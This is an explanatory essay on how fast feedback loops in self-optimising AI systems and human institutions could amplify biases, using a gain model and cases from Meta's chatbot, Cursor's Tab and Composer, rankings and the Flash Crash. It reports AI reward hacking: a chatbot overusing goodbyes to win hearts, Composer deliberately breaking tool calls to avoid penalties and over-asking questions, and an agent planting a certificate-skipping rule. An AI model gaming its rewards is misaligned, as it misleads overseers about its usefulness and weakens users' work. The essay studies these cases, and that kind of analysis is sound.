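# How fast and how widely could a self-optimising AI learner amplify its own biases?

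## What is a self-optimising learner, and when does a feedback loop amplify a bias?

A self-optimising learner is a system that uses its own outputs, experience or results to change its later behaviour, with little or no human review of each change. Chatbots that retrain on their users' reactions and software agents that rewrite their own instructions after each task come close to this description. Such a learner is part of a feedback loop, in which a system's actions change what it later learns from. Human institutions have similar loops. A bank that turns away a group of applicants never finds out whether they would have repaid, so its records continue to support the refusals. The worry about AI is that such a loop could repeat in hours instead of years, and in a great many places at once.

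That worry combines three properties that vary independently. Speed is how often the loop repeats, strength is how much each cycle enlarges an existing error, and scale is how many people or systems the error reaches. Even a very fast loop can be harmless if each cycle shrinks the error.

### An assistant that learns from hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a real system that has most of the parts of a self-optimising learner. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. The team collected a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a language model to predict how likely a reply is to get a heart. That model served as an evaluator, which is anything that scores a learner's output. An evaluator can also be a person, a test or a proof checker. The heart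 is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want, in this case satisfied users.

In the update that followed, a larger language model wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, the evaluator picked the best, and training shifted the model towards those answers. Two other evaluators, one for helpfulness and one for safety, scored answers to separate sets of prompts. This kind of training ends in a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that the owner can deploy or restore. Once it is deployed, users' reactions can supply the data for another round of training.

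In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, the version that Meta had trained most strongly to earn hearts from users received 28% more of them than the baseline. The share of its replies containing "bye" was 2.8%, compared with 0.72% for the baseline, and in some conversations it said goodbye in every reply. A more mildly trained version received 9.7% more hearts and used "bye" in 2.0% of replies. Han and colleagues attributed the increase in goodbyes to the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to leave one as they end a conversation. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Helpfulness scores fell by 16% in the most strongly trained version.

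The cycle time, written τ, is the time from a system's action to the next update that has learned from that action. One round of training here took one to two days on 256 high-end processors, but τ was surely longer. At one heart per thousand replies, collecting 100,000 hearts takes something like 100 million replies, and the live trial and the release add more time. Meta's assistant was only partly self-optimising, because people chose the weight on each score, read the outputs and treated the farewells as a limit on how far to push. It would be fully self-optimising if those people were removed and the reactions to each checkpoint trained its successor.

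### Bias as error, as unfairness and as preference

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, argue that debates about biased algorithms get confused because some people use "bias" as a description and others as an accusation. They use an older, neutral sense of the word, deviation from a standard. Bias here similarly means a systematic deviation from the truth or from the intended behaviour. "Systematic" matters because random errors tend to cancel out, while errors in one direction add up. The assistant's surplus farewells are a bias because nobody intended it to end conversations that the user wanted to continue.

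Unfairness between groups is one kind of bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a healthcare algorithm that tried to identify high-need patients by how much their care cost. As a result, fewer Black patients received support. As far as anyone has reported, the farewells harm no such group. Amplification follows the same arithmetic in both cases, though the moral stakes differ.

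Inductive bias, by contrast, is the set of built-in preferences a learner uses to choose among explanations that fit its data equally well. Gordon and DesJardins, in a 1995 article on how learning programs select such preferences, start from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Every learner needs one. In the hearts example, users may be rewarding conversations that went well, which happen to end in goodbyes, or they may be rewarding the word itself. If the records fit both explanations equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it acts on. Having an inductive bias is therefore not a fault, but a badly matched one can produce systematic error.

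### How deep the self-change goes

A learner can change more than its answers. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of systems that improve themselves, divide a learner into a policy h, which performs the task, an inductive bias B, which governs how the policy learns, and an update function U, which governs how B changes. They use B broadly, so that it takes in the training objective, the rules for selecting data and the starting point of training. One cycle then looks like this:

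h(t+1) = A[B(t); h(t), E(t+1)]

(B(t+1), U(t+1)) = U(t)[B(t), h(t+1), F(t+1)]

Here A is the learning process, E is new experience, and F is feedback on how the system and its earlier attempts at improvement performed. The current B turns experience into a new policy, and then the current U turns feedback into a new B and possibly a new U.

The survey illustrates the depths with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. At the shallowest depth, the agent adds the instruction "run the tests first" to its own prompt, which changes only h. At the next depth, it rewrites the rule that picks training examples so that more of them show a missed test and its correction. This changes B and every policy later trained under the rule. At the last depth, the agent replaces the procedure it uses to revise such rules, for example by switching from a simple count of failures to a search over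 several candidate rules. This changes U. Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that reach this depth and reuse the revised U in later cycles. Meta's assistant changed only h, because engineers controlled B and U.

How deeply a learner can change itself affects how long an error lasts. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a working agent and its own editing procedure. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed certificates, which are security credentials that no outside party vouches for. The editing agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set of tasks. Because the experimenters planted the fault, the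 case shows that an error can persist through self-change, but not how often one would arise unprompted.

### The gain model

Whether a bias grows from cycle to cycle comes down to two numbers:

b(t+1) = g·b(t) + s

Here b(t) is the bias after t cycles, in whatever unit suits the case; for the assistant it could be the percentage of replies with an uncalled-for goodbye. The loop gain g is the factor by which one cycle multiplies the bias that already exists. The term s is fresh bias that each cycle adds regardless of what was there before. Repeating the step t times gives, for any g other than 1,

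b(t) = gᵗ·b(0) + s·(1 − gᵗ)/(1 − g)

Suppose g = 0.95 and s = 1 percentage point, with no bias at the start. Each cycle removes a twentieth of the existing bias and adds one point. The bias reaches about 10 points after 14 cycles and 18 after 45, then levels off at s/(1 − g) = 20 points, where each cycle removes as much as it adds. The final bias is 20 times what a single cycle adds, so an auditor who checked only one update would find a one-point problem.

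If g = 1.05 and s = 0, a bias that starts at zero stays there, but a bias of 1 point grows by 5% a cycle and doubles in ln 2/ln 1.05, or about 14, cycles. This is runaway, the growth of a bias with a gain above 1, which continues until something limits it. A bias measured as a percentage can't exceed 100%, which the 1-point bias would reach after about 94 cycles if nothing stopped it earlier.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) prove a similar limit for a model that retrains on data from the internet, where each round adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the previous model. If training never adds more than an error δ to the bias of its data, the total amplification stays below δ·(m + k)/m, however many rounds pass. With s = δ and g = k/(m + k), the model's share of the new labels, this bound equals s/(1 − g). A gain of 0.95 then corresponds to models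 writing 95 of every 100 new labels. Amplification approaches the ceiling more slowly than in the simple model because the old data stay in the pool and dilute each new round.

They also show where s can come from. Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of women in hospital clothing that give no clue to the job, with two thirds labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor". If it always picks the most likely answer, it will label every new photograph of this kind "nurse", which adds 33 percentage points of bias in one step. A model that guesses "nurse" two thirds of the time adds none. Both have learned the same proportions, so the difference comes from the rule that turns those proportions into answers.

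*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) is more general and follows the whole distribution of a model's errors through repeated retraining. The errors shrink to zero in one limit and spread without bound in the other. The rule linking one round to the next may change over time, so a real loop need not have a fixed gain. A model can still become biased as these errors shrink, because Veprikov and colleagues compute them against data that already contain the model's own earlier predictions. For example, if buyers follow a model's house price predictions, the predictions can come to match market prices perfectly while both drift away from what the houses would otherwise fetch. The b in the gain model therefore has to be a distance from some standard outside the loop.

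In Meta's trial, the "bye" share rose by about 2 points in a single turn of the loop, which is not enough to separate g from s. To measure the gain, someone would have to train again on users' reactions to the new assistant, which says goodbye more often. The habit might compound if its goodbyes kept attracting heart reactions, but it would fade if users tired of them.

### What a shorter cycle changes

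In the runaway case, the bias doubles in about 14 cycles, however long each cycle is. That takes about 14 years at one cycle a year, or about 71 hours at one cycle every five hours, a pace that commercial retraining has begun to reach. With g = 0.95, the bias speeds up by the same factor, reaching 10 points in under three days instead of nearly 14 years, but it still stops at 20. A shorter cycle makes a bias grow sooner but doesn't change whether it keeps growing, which depends on the gain. Speed still matters because people need time to notice and repair a bias, and they may not be able to keep up with one that doubles in three days.

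The 71-hour figure applies only if every five-hour update amplifies the bias as much as the yearly one did. Shorter cycles usually carry smaller updates, since five hours of use yield far less new data than a year. If an owner splits a yearly update with a gain of 1.05 into 1,752 five-hourly updates with the same combined gain, each has a gain of about 1.000028, and the bias still takes 14 years to double. A fair comparison between loops therefore uses growth per unit of time, ln(g)/τ. A claim that a loop is dangerous because it runs a thousand times faster is incomplete without the gain per cycle.

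### Five places where the loop can close

The gain model doesn't specify how a decision feeds back into the learner. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts the routes into five types. It then simulates each type with a recommender that decides whether to show one video to each of 1,000 users in two groups.

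| Loop | What the decision changes | Bias it can affect | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who stays in the pool | Representation: the data under-represent some people | Group 2 shrinks from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | People's actual traits | Historical: the data are accurate, but past decisions shaped the people | Interests polarise and the gap between the groups widens |
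| Feature | The recorded signs of those traits | Measurement: the record fits some people worse than others | An initial underestimate of group 2's interest disappears |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | Representation | Errors vanish quickly for group 1 and much later for group 2 |
| Outcome | The result that training later treats as the truth | Measurement | Predictions of interest, on a scale from 0 to 1, settle about 0.2 too high for group 1 and 0.2 too low for group 2 |

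Surprisingly, the feature loop corrected the initial bias. At the start, the records understated group 2's interest by 0.2. Each recommendation then produced a new, accurate observation of what the user did, and these observations gradually outweighed the initial error. In the gain model's terms, g was below 1 and s was zero, so the bias shrank towards zero. Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias, depending on the route. The correction here assumes that clicks reveal interest accurately. If each round had added a little new distortion, the bias would have settled somewhere above zero.

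By contrast, the two groups in the sampling loop started almost equal in number, so there was no initial shortage of group 2 to amplify, but the loop still drove that group down to 9% of the users, where it stayed. Most of the simulated loops also settled, which fits poorly with the common idea that positive feedback (the kind that reinforces a deviation) must make the deviation grow without limit. Pagan and colleagues reject that idea in general but accept it for linear systems. That exception is too broad, because the loop with g = 0.95 is linear and feeds part of every deviation back in the same direction, yet it settles at 20 points.

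Several feedback routes can operate in one system. An assistant that learns from heart reactions gets feedback only on the replies it gave. Users who dislike its manner may leave, which removes their opinions from the feedback, while those who stay may come to expect a cheerful goodbye. Each route has its own gain, so one can strengthen a bias while another weakens it.

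## How do feedback loops run in human institutions, and what keeps them slow?

Loops like the bank's also run in universities, scientific careers and ordinary offices, and in police forces, whose crime records depend on where officers patrol. Most take months or years to complete a cycle. Institutions also have brakes that lengthen the cycle, lower the gain or limit how far a bias spreads. An institution that automates a loop can lose some of these brakes without anyone deciding to remove them.

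### Rankings: one cycle a year

The magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks American colleges each August and graduate schools each April. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes reactions inside the schools that range from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fear of dismissal. Most educators dislike the method, but they can't ignore the rankings, because a change in rank affects how many people apply and how alumni and employers see the school.

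Those reactions feed back into the rankings. A school that drops in rank attracts fewer strong applicants, so next year's entrants have lower test scores, which count towards its next rank. Part of the score also comes from a survey in which academics rate each other's schools, and a rater who knows little about a school may fall back on its last published rank. Law schools also break their rank into its components, pick the ones they can most easily control, and set targets for entrants' grades and test scores. The rank is a proxy reward for quality, so a school can engage in reward hacking by spending its scholarship money on high scorers to raise its rank without teaching anyone better.

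Each cycle takes twelve months, although some effects take longer. Law students who enroll after a good year won't appear in the employment figures until they graduate three years later. Emergency meetings are good evidence that the loop exists, but they are little help in estimating its gain. The gain exceeds 1 only if a school that is ten places too low this year ends up more than ten places too low next year.

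### Recognition: a cycle of several years

Scientific reputation isn't published on a set date, and its feedback loop is slower. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for a contribution and unknown ones too little. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Because the laureates benefit from this imbalance, their testimony is more believable than the same complaint from people who lost out.

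Recognition brings a scientist better facilities and more attention from other scientists. These help the scientist produce the next result and make readers more likely to notice it. One turn of this loop, from a discovery through publication, recognition and funding to another discovery, must usually take several years. The loop also runs through students, and that route takes a generation. Of 55 American Nobel laureates, 34 had worked under earlier laureates when they were young.

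Merton also saw a use for the bias. Any one chemist read only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, so scientists needed some way to choose, and looking for a familiar name was quick. This becomes a problem when scientists rely on the name instead of judging the work. A committee of the British Association once rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh because his name had come off the manuscript, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it.

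It is hard to tell how much of the concentration in science comes from this loop. Six universities produced 22% of American doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of the doctoral graduates who later won Nobel prizes. Cumulative advantage would produce that pattern, but it would also appear if the six universities were good at choosing and training students. Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often journal editors and referees favoured famous authors.

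### Competency traps: a cycle for each choice of method

A learner can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate records. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe the competency trap, in which an organisation does well enough with an inferior method that it never gets the practice that would make a better method worth using.

Suppose an office scores its methods by results, and the result equals a method's potential multiplied by the staff's skill with it. The old method has a potential of 70 and the staff are 90% skilled, so it scores 63. The new one has a potential of 100, but the staff are only 50% skilled, so it scores 50. The office sensibly picks the old method. Practice then raises the staff's skill with it to 95%, and its lead grows from 13 points to 16.5. The lead peaks at 20 points, when the staff have fully mastered the old method. The office's records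 are accurate, but it would be a mistake to read the scores as a measure of the methods alone, because they also reflect practice.

People avoid the trap if the new method is much better than the old one. With a potential of 150, it would score 75 at half skill and beat the old method immediately. People also avoid the trap if they learn the new method quickly. Even with its original potential of 100, it would score 70 if training raised their skill to 70%. Levitt and March find that learning a new routine quickly makes a trap less likely, while settling quickly on one routine among several makes it more likely. The cycle time is the interval between one choice of method and the next, perhaps a day for a clerk choosing between two programs and years for a firm choosing machinery.

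### March's simulation: why fast learners can leave an organisation ignorant

March (1991) illustrated the point about speed with a simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. In the simulation, reality consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. Each of 50 people starts out right, wrong or undecided about each fact, with equal probability. The organisation has a "code", the official beliefs in its procedures and rules, which starts out undecided about everything.

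In each period, people learn from the code. Someone who disagrees with it about a fact adopts its belief with probability p₁, unless the code has no belief about that fact. The code also learns from people, but only from those who are right about more facts than it is. If k more of these people disagree with the code than agree with it, its belief stays the same with probability (1 − p₂)ᵏ. For example, this probability is 12.5% when p₂ = 0.5 and k = 3.

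Eventually everyone agrees with the code, and the shared beliefs stop changing, whether they are true or false. March found that organisations ended up knowing more when p₁ was low, meaning individuals were slow to adopt the code's beliefs. They did best when the code also learned quickly from those individuals.

Suppose an organisation's code gets one fact wrong, and about 17 of the 50 people started out right. If people learn from the code quickly (p₁ = 0.9) and it stays wrong for two periods, each of the 17 has a 1% chance of still being right, so probably nobody is left to correct the code. If they learn slowly (p₁ = 0.1), each has an 81% chance, so about 14 are left. Fast learning helps individuals at first, since the code is usually more accurate than the average person, but it removes the disagreement that could have improved the code.

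"Fast" here means that each cycle pulls people strongly towards the code, however long the cycle takes. The parameter p₁ measures the strength of that pull.

When March combined fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) with slow ones (p₁ = 0.1), the organisation ended up knowing more than a uniform one with the same average learning rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so no individual had much reason to be slow.

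He then let reality change, with each fact having a 2% chance of flipping in every period. In an organisation with fixed membership, beliefs became more accurate at first, then declined until they were no better than chance, because once everyone agreed, nobody could introduce a correction. Giving each person a 10% chance of being replaced in every period prevented this decline. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of them were right where the code was wrong.

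Nobody in March's model observes reality or learns directly from a colleague, yet the code somehow learns only from people who are more accurate than it is. In a real organisation, seniority or confidence may determine whose beliefs count, and preserving disagreement is less useful if the organisation then copies the wrong people. The model's newcomers also hold random beliefs, whereas employers often hire people who fit in, which March acknowledged would weaken the benefit of turnover. He ran each setting 80 times and reported that the pattern didn't depend on the number of facts or people, but he was simulating an organisation rather than measuring real ones.

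### The brakes also delay repair

Anything that slows a bias may also slow its removal. The correction delay, written D, is the time from the start of a harmful change until its repair takes effect. In the simplest case, the annual ranking cycle, a school has a year to respond before the next round, but an undeserved fall in rank in April normally stands until the following April.

Staff turnover lowers the gain instead, by bringing in people who don't yet share the official beliefs. It can also make repair harder. Levitt and March note that organisations lose lessons when many new members arrive at once, and those lessons may include why someone abolished a bad rule. Turnover doesn't speed up when an organisation learns faster. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, an organisation that learns once a year replaces 10% of its people per cycle, while one that learns daily replaces about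 0.03%. In March's model, the daily learner could settle on a false belief long before enough newcomers arrived to challenge it.

Dissent keeps an alternative available. Levitt and March describe "deviant memories", rival accounts of what happened that survive in subgroups and become influential when the dominant faction weakens. New leaders also tend to judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did. But a correct minority may have to wait years for a change of leadership, and people can also oppose a correction. Supporters of a failing policy often conclude that the organisation didn't pursue it vigorously enough.

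Appeals can be slower still. Merton compares history to an appellate court that reverses the errors of contemporaries. The mathematician Joseph Fourier waited 13 years for the French Academy to publish his paper on heat, and scientists who die before the Nobel committee recognises them can't receive the prize later. Letting people overrule decisions can likewise correct errors or delay their correction. Bugga and Price's *Cycles and Loops* describes how doctors' biases can drive some patients to withdraw from care, which the doctors then take as proof that those patients are uncooperative. An AI system that detected the bias might help, but doctors who share it could override its recommendations and delay the correction.

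Writing down a practice and teaching it to others takes time and money, which limits how widely it spreads. A bad habit may therefore stay in one office, and so may its remedy. Levitt and March observed in 1988 that computers were making routines cheaper to record and more reliable to retrieve. They regarded the reliability as a mixed blessing, because staff who retrieve a rule imperfectly sometimes check whether it still makes sense or stumble on a better one. Easy copying also makes evidence look stronger than it is, because when organisations pool their experience, part of what each one learns from the others may be information it gave them.

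### What happened when markets automated the loop

Many reactions in financial markets were already automated by 2010. In the Flash Crash of 6 May that year, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The main account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staffs of the SEC and CFTC, which regulate American securities and futures markets.

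At 2:32 p.m., a large investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, the firm had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time, selling all 75,000 took about 20 minutes.

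Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the initial selling raised volume, which made the program sell faster. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within seconds, added to the volume by passing contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, the program would sell about 2,400 more contracts in the next minute because of that burst alone.

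The gain model gives a rough threshold for this loop. If each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading within the minute, the program sells 0.09m contracts in response, so the gain exceeds 1 when m is above about 11. Because m is unlikely to stay constant in a panic, this illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate what happened.

Other traders were selling too. According to the passages of the regulators' report that Mother Jones (2010) reprinted, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, by 2:45. All the sellers who wanted to reduce their holdings, rather than resell quickly, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while the corresponding buyers bought only about 50,000. The feedback loop made an existing shortage of buyers worse.

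At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange didn't execute them. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. The sell program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, so the recovery can't have depended on switching it off. More plausibly, the pause gave other traders time to reassess and broke the link between their reactions and the program's sales. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing fits, and the regulators credited the pause.

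The automatic safeguard acted about 13 minutes after the sale began, before anyone could have understood the cause. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. The safeguard covered only one market, however, and a second shortage of buyers hit individual shares at about 2:45. Some trades went through at token prices that dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them.

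Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no comparable brake on 1 August 2012. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm traces the failure to a software update that reached only seven of its eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, new orders activated obsolete code that could no longer recognise when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, the firm made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million. At one point staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old code there too. Knight's losses came from speed and scale without a self-reinforcing bias, as the program kept going because it received no feedback about what it had already done.

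Neither Knight's program nor the sell program in the Flash Crash learned anything. Both reacted quickly, but the sell program followed the same 9% rule at 2:51 as at 2:32, and Knight's old code was unchanged after 4 million trades. Once the programs stopped, nobody had to find and undo an altered rule. A self-optimising learner that updated itself during those minutes could have carried what it learned into the next day's trading, even after prices recovered.

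## How fast do the learning loops of AI systems run now?

AI systems learn from their own behaviour in loops that take from seconds to years. The fastest loops tend to have the least lasting effects. A chatbot can revise an answer in seconds, but the revision is lost when the conversation ends. Retraining on users' reactions takes hours and changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards.

| Loop | Cycle time | What persists | Example |
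|---|---|---|---|
| Revision within one conversation | Seconds to minutes | Nothing, once the conversation ends | Self-Refine, 2023 |
| Notes kept between tasks | Minutes to days | Text, until someone edits or deletes it | Cursor Projects, autumn 2026 |
| Retraining on live use | Hours, in the fastest products | Changed weights, for every user of the new checkpoint | Composer, March 2026 |
| Periodic post-training | Weeks to months | Changed weights on the same base model | Composer 2 to Composer 2.5, March to May 2026 |
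| New model generation | Months | A new base model, perhaps with old data and scoring rules | Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 |
| Model text returning through the web | Months to years | Public text that any developer can train on | Published code that a model helped write |

The times for conversations, notes and web text are rough estimates, because they depend on how people use a system and when developers gather new data.

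### What each loop leaves behind

In Self-Refine, a language model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it without changing its weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks self-improvement methods by how long their effects last. A revised answer is gone when the episode ends, and a weight change made for a single session usually lasts only for that session. Changes to an agent's instructions, tools and memory accumulate indefinitely. A user's complaint may improve a model's answer while it is part of the conversation, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the improvement disappears once the complaint is no longer there.

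Notes make such changes last. *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta* describes Projects, a feature of the AI code editor Cursor that keeps a shared context for many agents over months of work. (Cursor was renamed Grok Build in November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) A note from one task can affect another a minute later, so this loop can be almost as quick as a conversation. Its effects can last far longer, and errors can build up without any retraining.

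Some researchers think that text of this kind could replace weight updates altogether. Patel reports their argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. They reason that if a new employee needs six months to become useful, a model might hold six months of work in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Patel himself complains that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data by not learning from deployment.

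Most models still learn in larger steps. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026 that developers usually adjust a model's weights in big chunks before deployment, so telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights. Cursor released Composer 2, a model for programming agents, in March 2026, and Chowdhry reported in *Cursor* (2026) that version 2.5 was available by 19 May. Cursor built both versions on Kimi K2.5, a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so a bias in that base model could persist through both releases.

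This kind of training contains a loop that runs faster than any retraining on live use. The model attempts simulated programming tasks, software scores the results, and the weights change. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with two of the engineers, Dmytro Dzhulgakov says each training step takes 5 to 15 minutes, which allows roughly 100 to 290 updates a day. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes versions that picked up habits during training, such as leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments or no longer using any tool except the terminal. The engineers sometimes added rewards to counter such habits. Errors from this loop don't reach users until a release.

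Counting launches overstates how quickly one generation of AI models follows another. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* gives 16 launches by ten Chinese companies in September 2026 and at least 10 to 12 launches or updates by the main American ones. That is nearly one a day, but the companies work in parallel, so a new model hasn't learned from one that another company launched the day before. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many AI models, which suggest that a model's use has a half-life of about six weeks. That figure indicates how fast a new model's biases could reach customers and how fast customers might leave an old model, but it doesn't measure how fast a model learns. AI systems that take over part of the research could shorten the interval between generations.

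The web loop cannot complete until a developer gathers new text and trains a model on it. Published material does get into models this way. According to Cursor, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory. That evidence doesn't cover text written by models, but such text can enter training the same way. Model-written text also stays online after the model's owner withdraws the checkpoint that produced it.

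### Tab: a new checkpoint within two hours

Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of retraining models on live use. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, long enough for 25 to 33 million requests at that rate. They write that most other providers release a new model only every few months.

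They explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

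The model then learns by a policy gradient, a method that lets the model's behaviour vary at random and makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely. The standard calculation assumes that the data came from the version being updated. After an update, the old data no longer meet that assumption, so Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new data before it can update the model again. Cursor's engineers shortened the cycle largely for this reason.

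The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from showing users fewer suggestions they would have rejected.

### Composer: from reaction to release in five hours

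Composer does longer jobs than Tab, reading files, running commands and editing code at a user's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe Cursor's live retraining in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* dates to late March 2026. They explain that simulated training can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer, so they wanted to learn from real users.

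The cycle starts in the editor, where software records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts the responses into rewards, and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint, including on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineering work. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint and begins again. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five checkpoints a day.

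Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without a sample size, margin of error or number of cycles, so outsiders can't calculate the improvement per cycle. Such a system also builds its rewards from signals like surviving edits and the absence of complaints, so better scores on these may partly reflect a model that has learned to raise the scores without being more useful.

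Composer had already learned to exploit its rewards in two ways. The first involved invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file. Cursor originally discarded these cases from the training data, so a broken call was never penalised, and Composer learned to break calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and the chance of success is 30%. An honest attempt then averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, while a broken call counts as 0. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. In this illustration, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than the average for an honest attempt.

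Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted some questions, since users' requests are often ambiguous, but this reward always favoured asking more. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until engineers noticed the fall in their monitoring and changed the reward. In the gain model, either a constant push towards questions (s) or a self-reinforcing habit (g above 1) could have caused the fall, and the published account doesn't show which.

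Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but is also more likely to be caught, because real users notice when a model doesn't help them. That is plausible where the reward measures what users want. In both of these cases it didn't, and further training would have strengthened the behaviour. The engineers stopped it by changing how they counted the evidence. Cursor hasn't said how long either exploit lasted, so its correction delay is unknown.

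By late 2026, other companies were selling continual learning to business customers, generally with people still involved:

- Trajectory retrains openly available models on feedback from its customers' applications. UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round* names Harvey and Rogo, which make AI tools for lawyers and financial analysts, as users. Experts in each field can define what counts as good work.
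- Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* advertises a "self-improvement loop, running in production". The system revises instructions and the use of tools, and retrains some models when necessary. Inc. Russia reports that the customer's specialists are meant to approve the changes, and that Noeri hasn't yet published independent comparisons.
- Hedra announced its Model Factory on 11 November. According to Business News This Week's *Hedra Launches Model Factory*, Hedra's researchers study how a deployed model performs, retrain it and release only versions that pass the customer's tests.

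If a person has to approve each change, their working hours limit how often the loop can run. In its account, Cursor mentions automatic tests before each release but doesn't say whether anyone approves the checkpoint.

### What limits the speed

How fast a system can learn depends on how soon users react and how much feedback they give. Tab gets feedback within moments of showing a suggestion, and Composer usually gets it within an hour of proposing an edit. Users accept or reject every suggestion Tab shows, whereas Meta's assistant received a heart on about one reply in a thousand. A product with a tenth of Tab's traffic would need ten times as long to gather the same amount of data.

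Learning from users takes many interactions because individual reactions are noisy. A user may delete good code after changing plans, or keep bad code without reading it. Averaging reduces this random error only with the square root of the number of interactions, so halving it takes four times as many. In simulated training, engineers can run 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task and compare them, as Dzhulgakov explains in Sequoia Capital's interview. But a real user provides only one attempt, which makes it hard to tell a poor answer from a difficult request. Cursor therefore uses very large batches for each live update.

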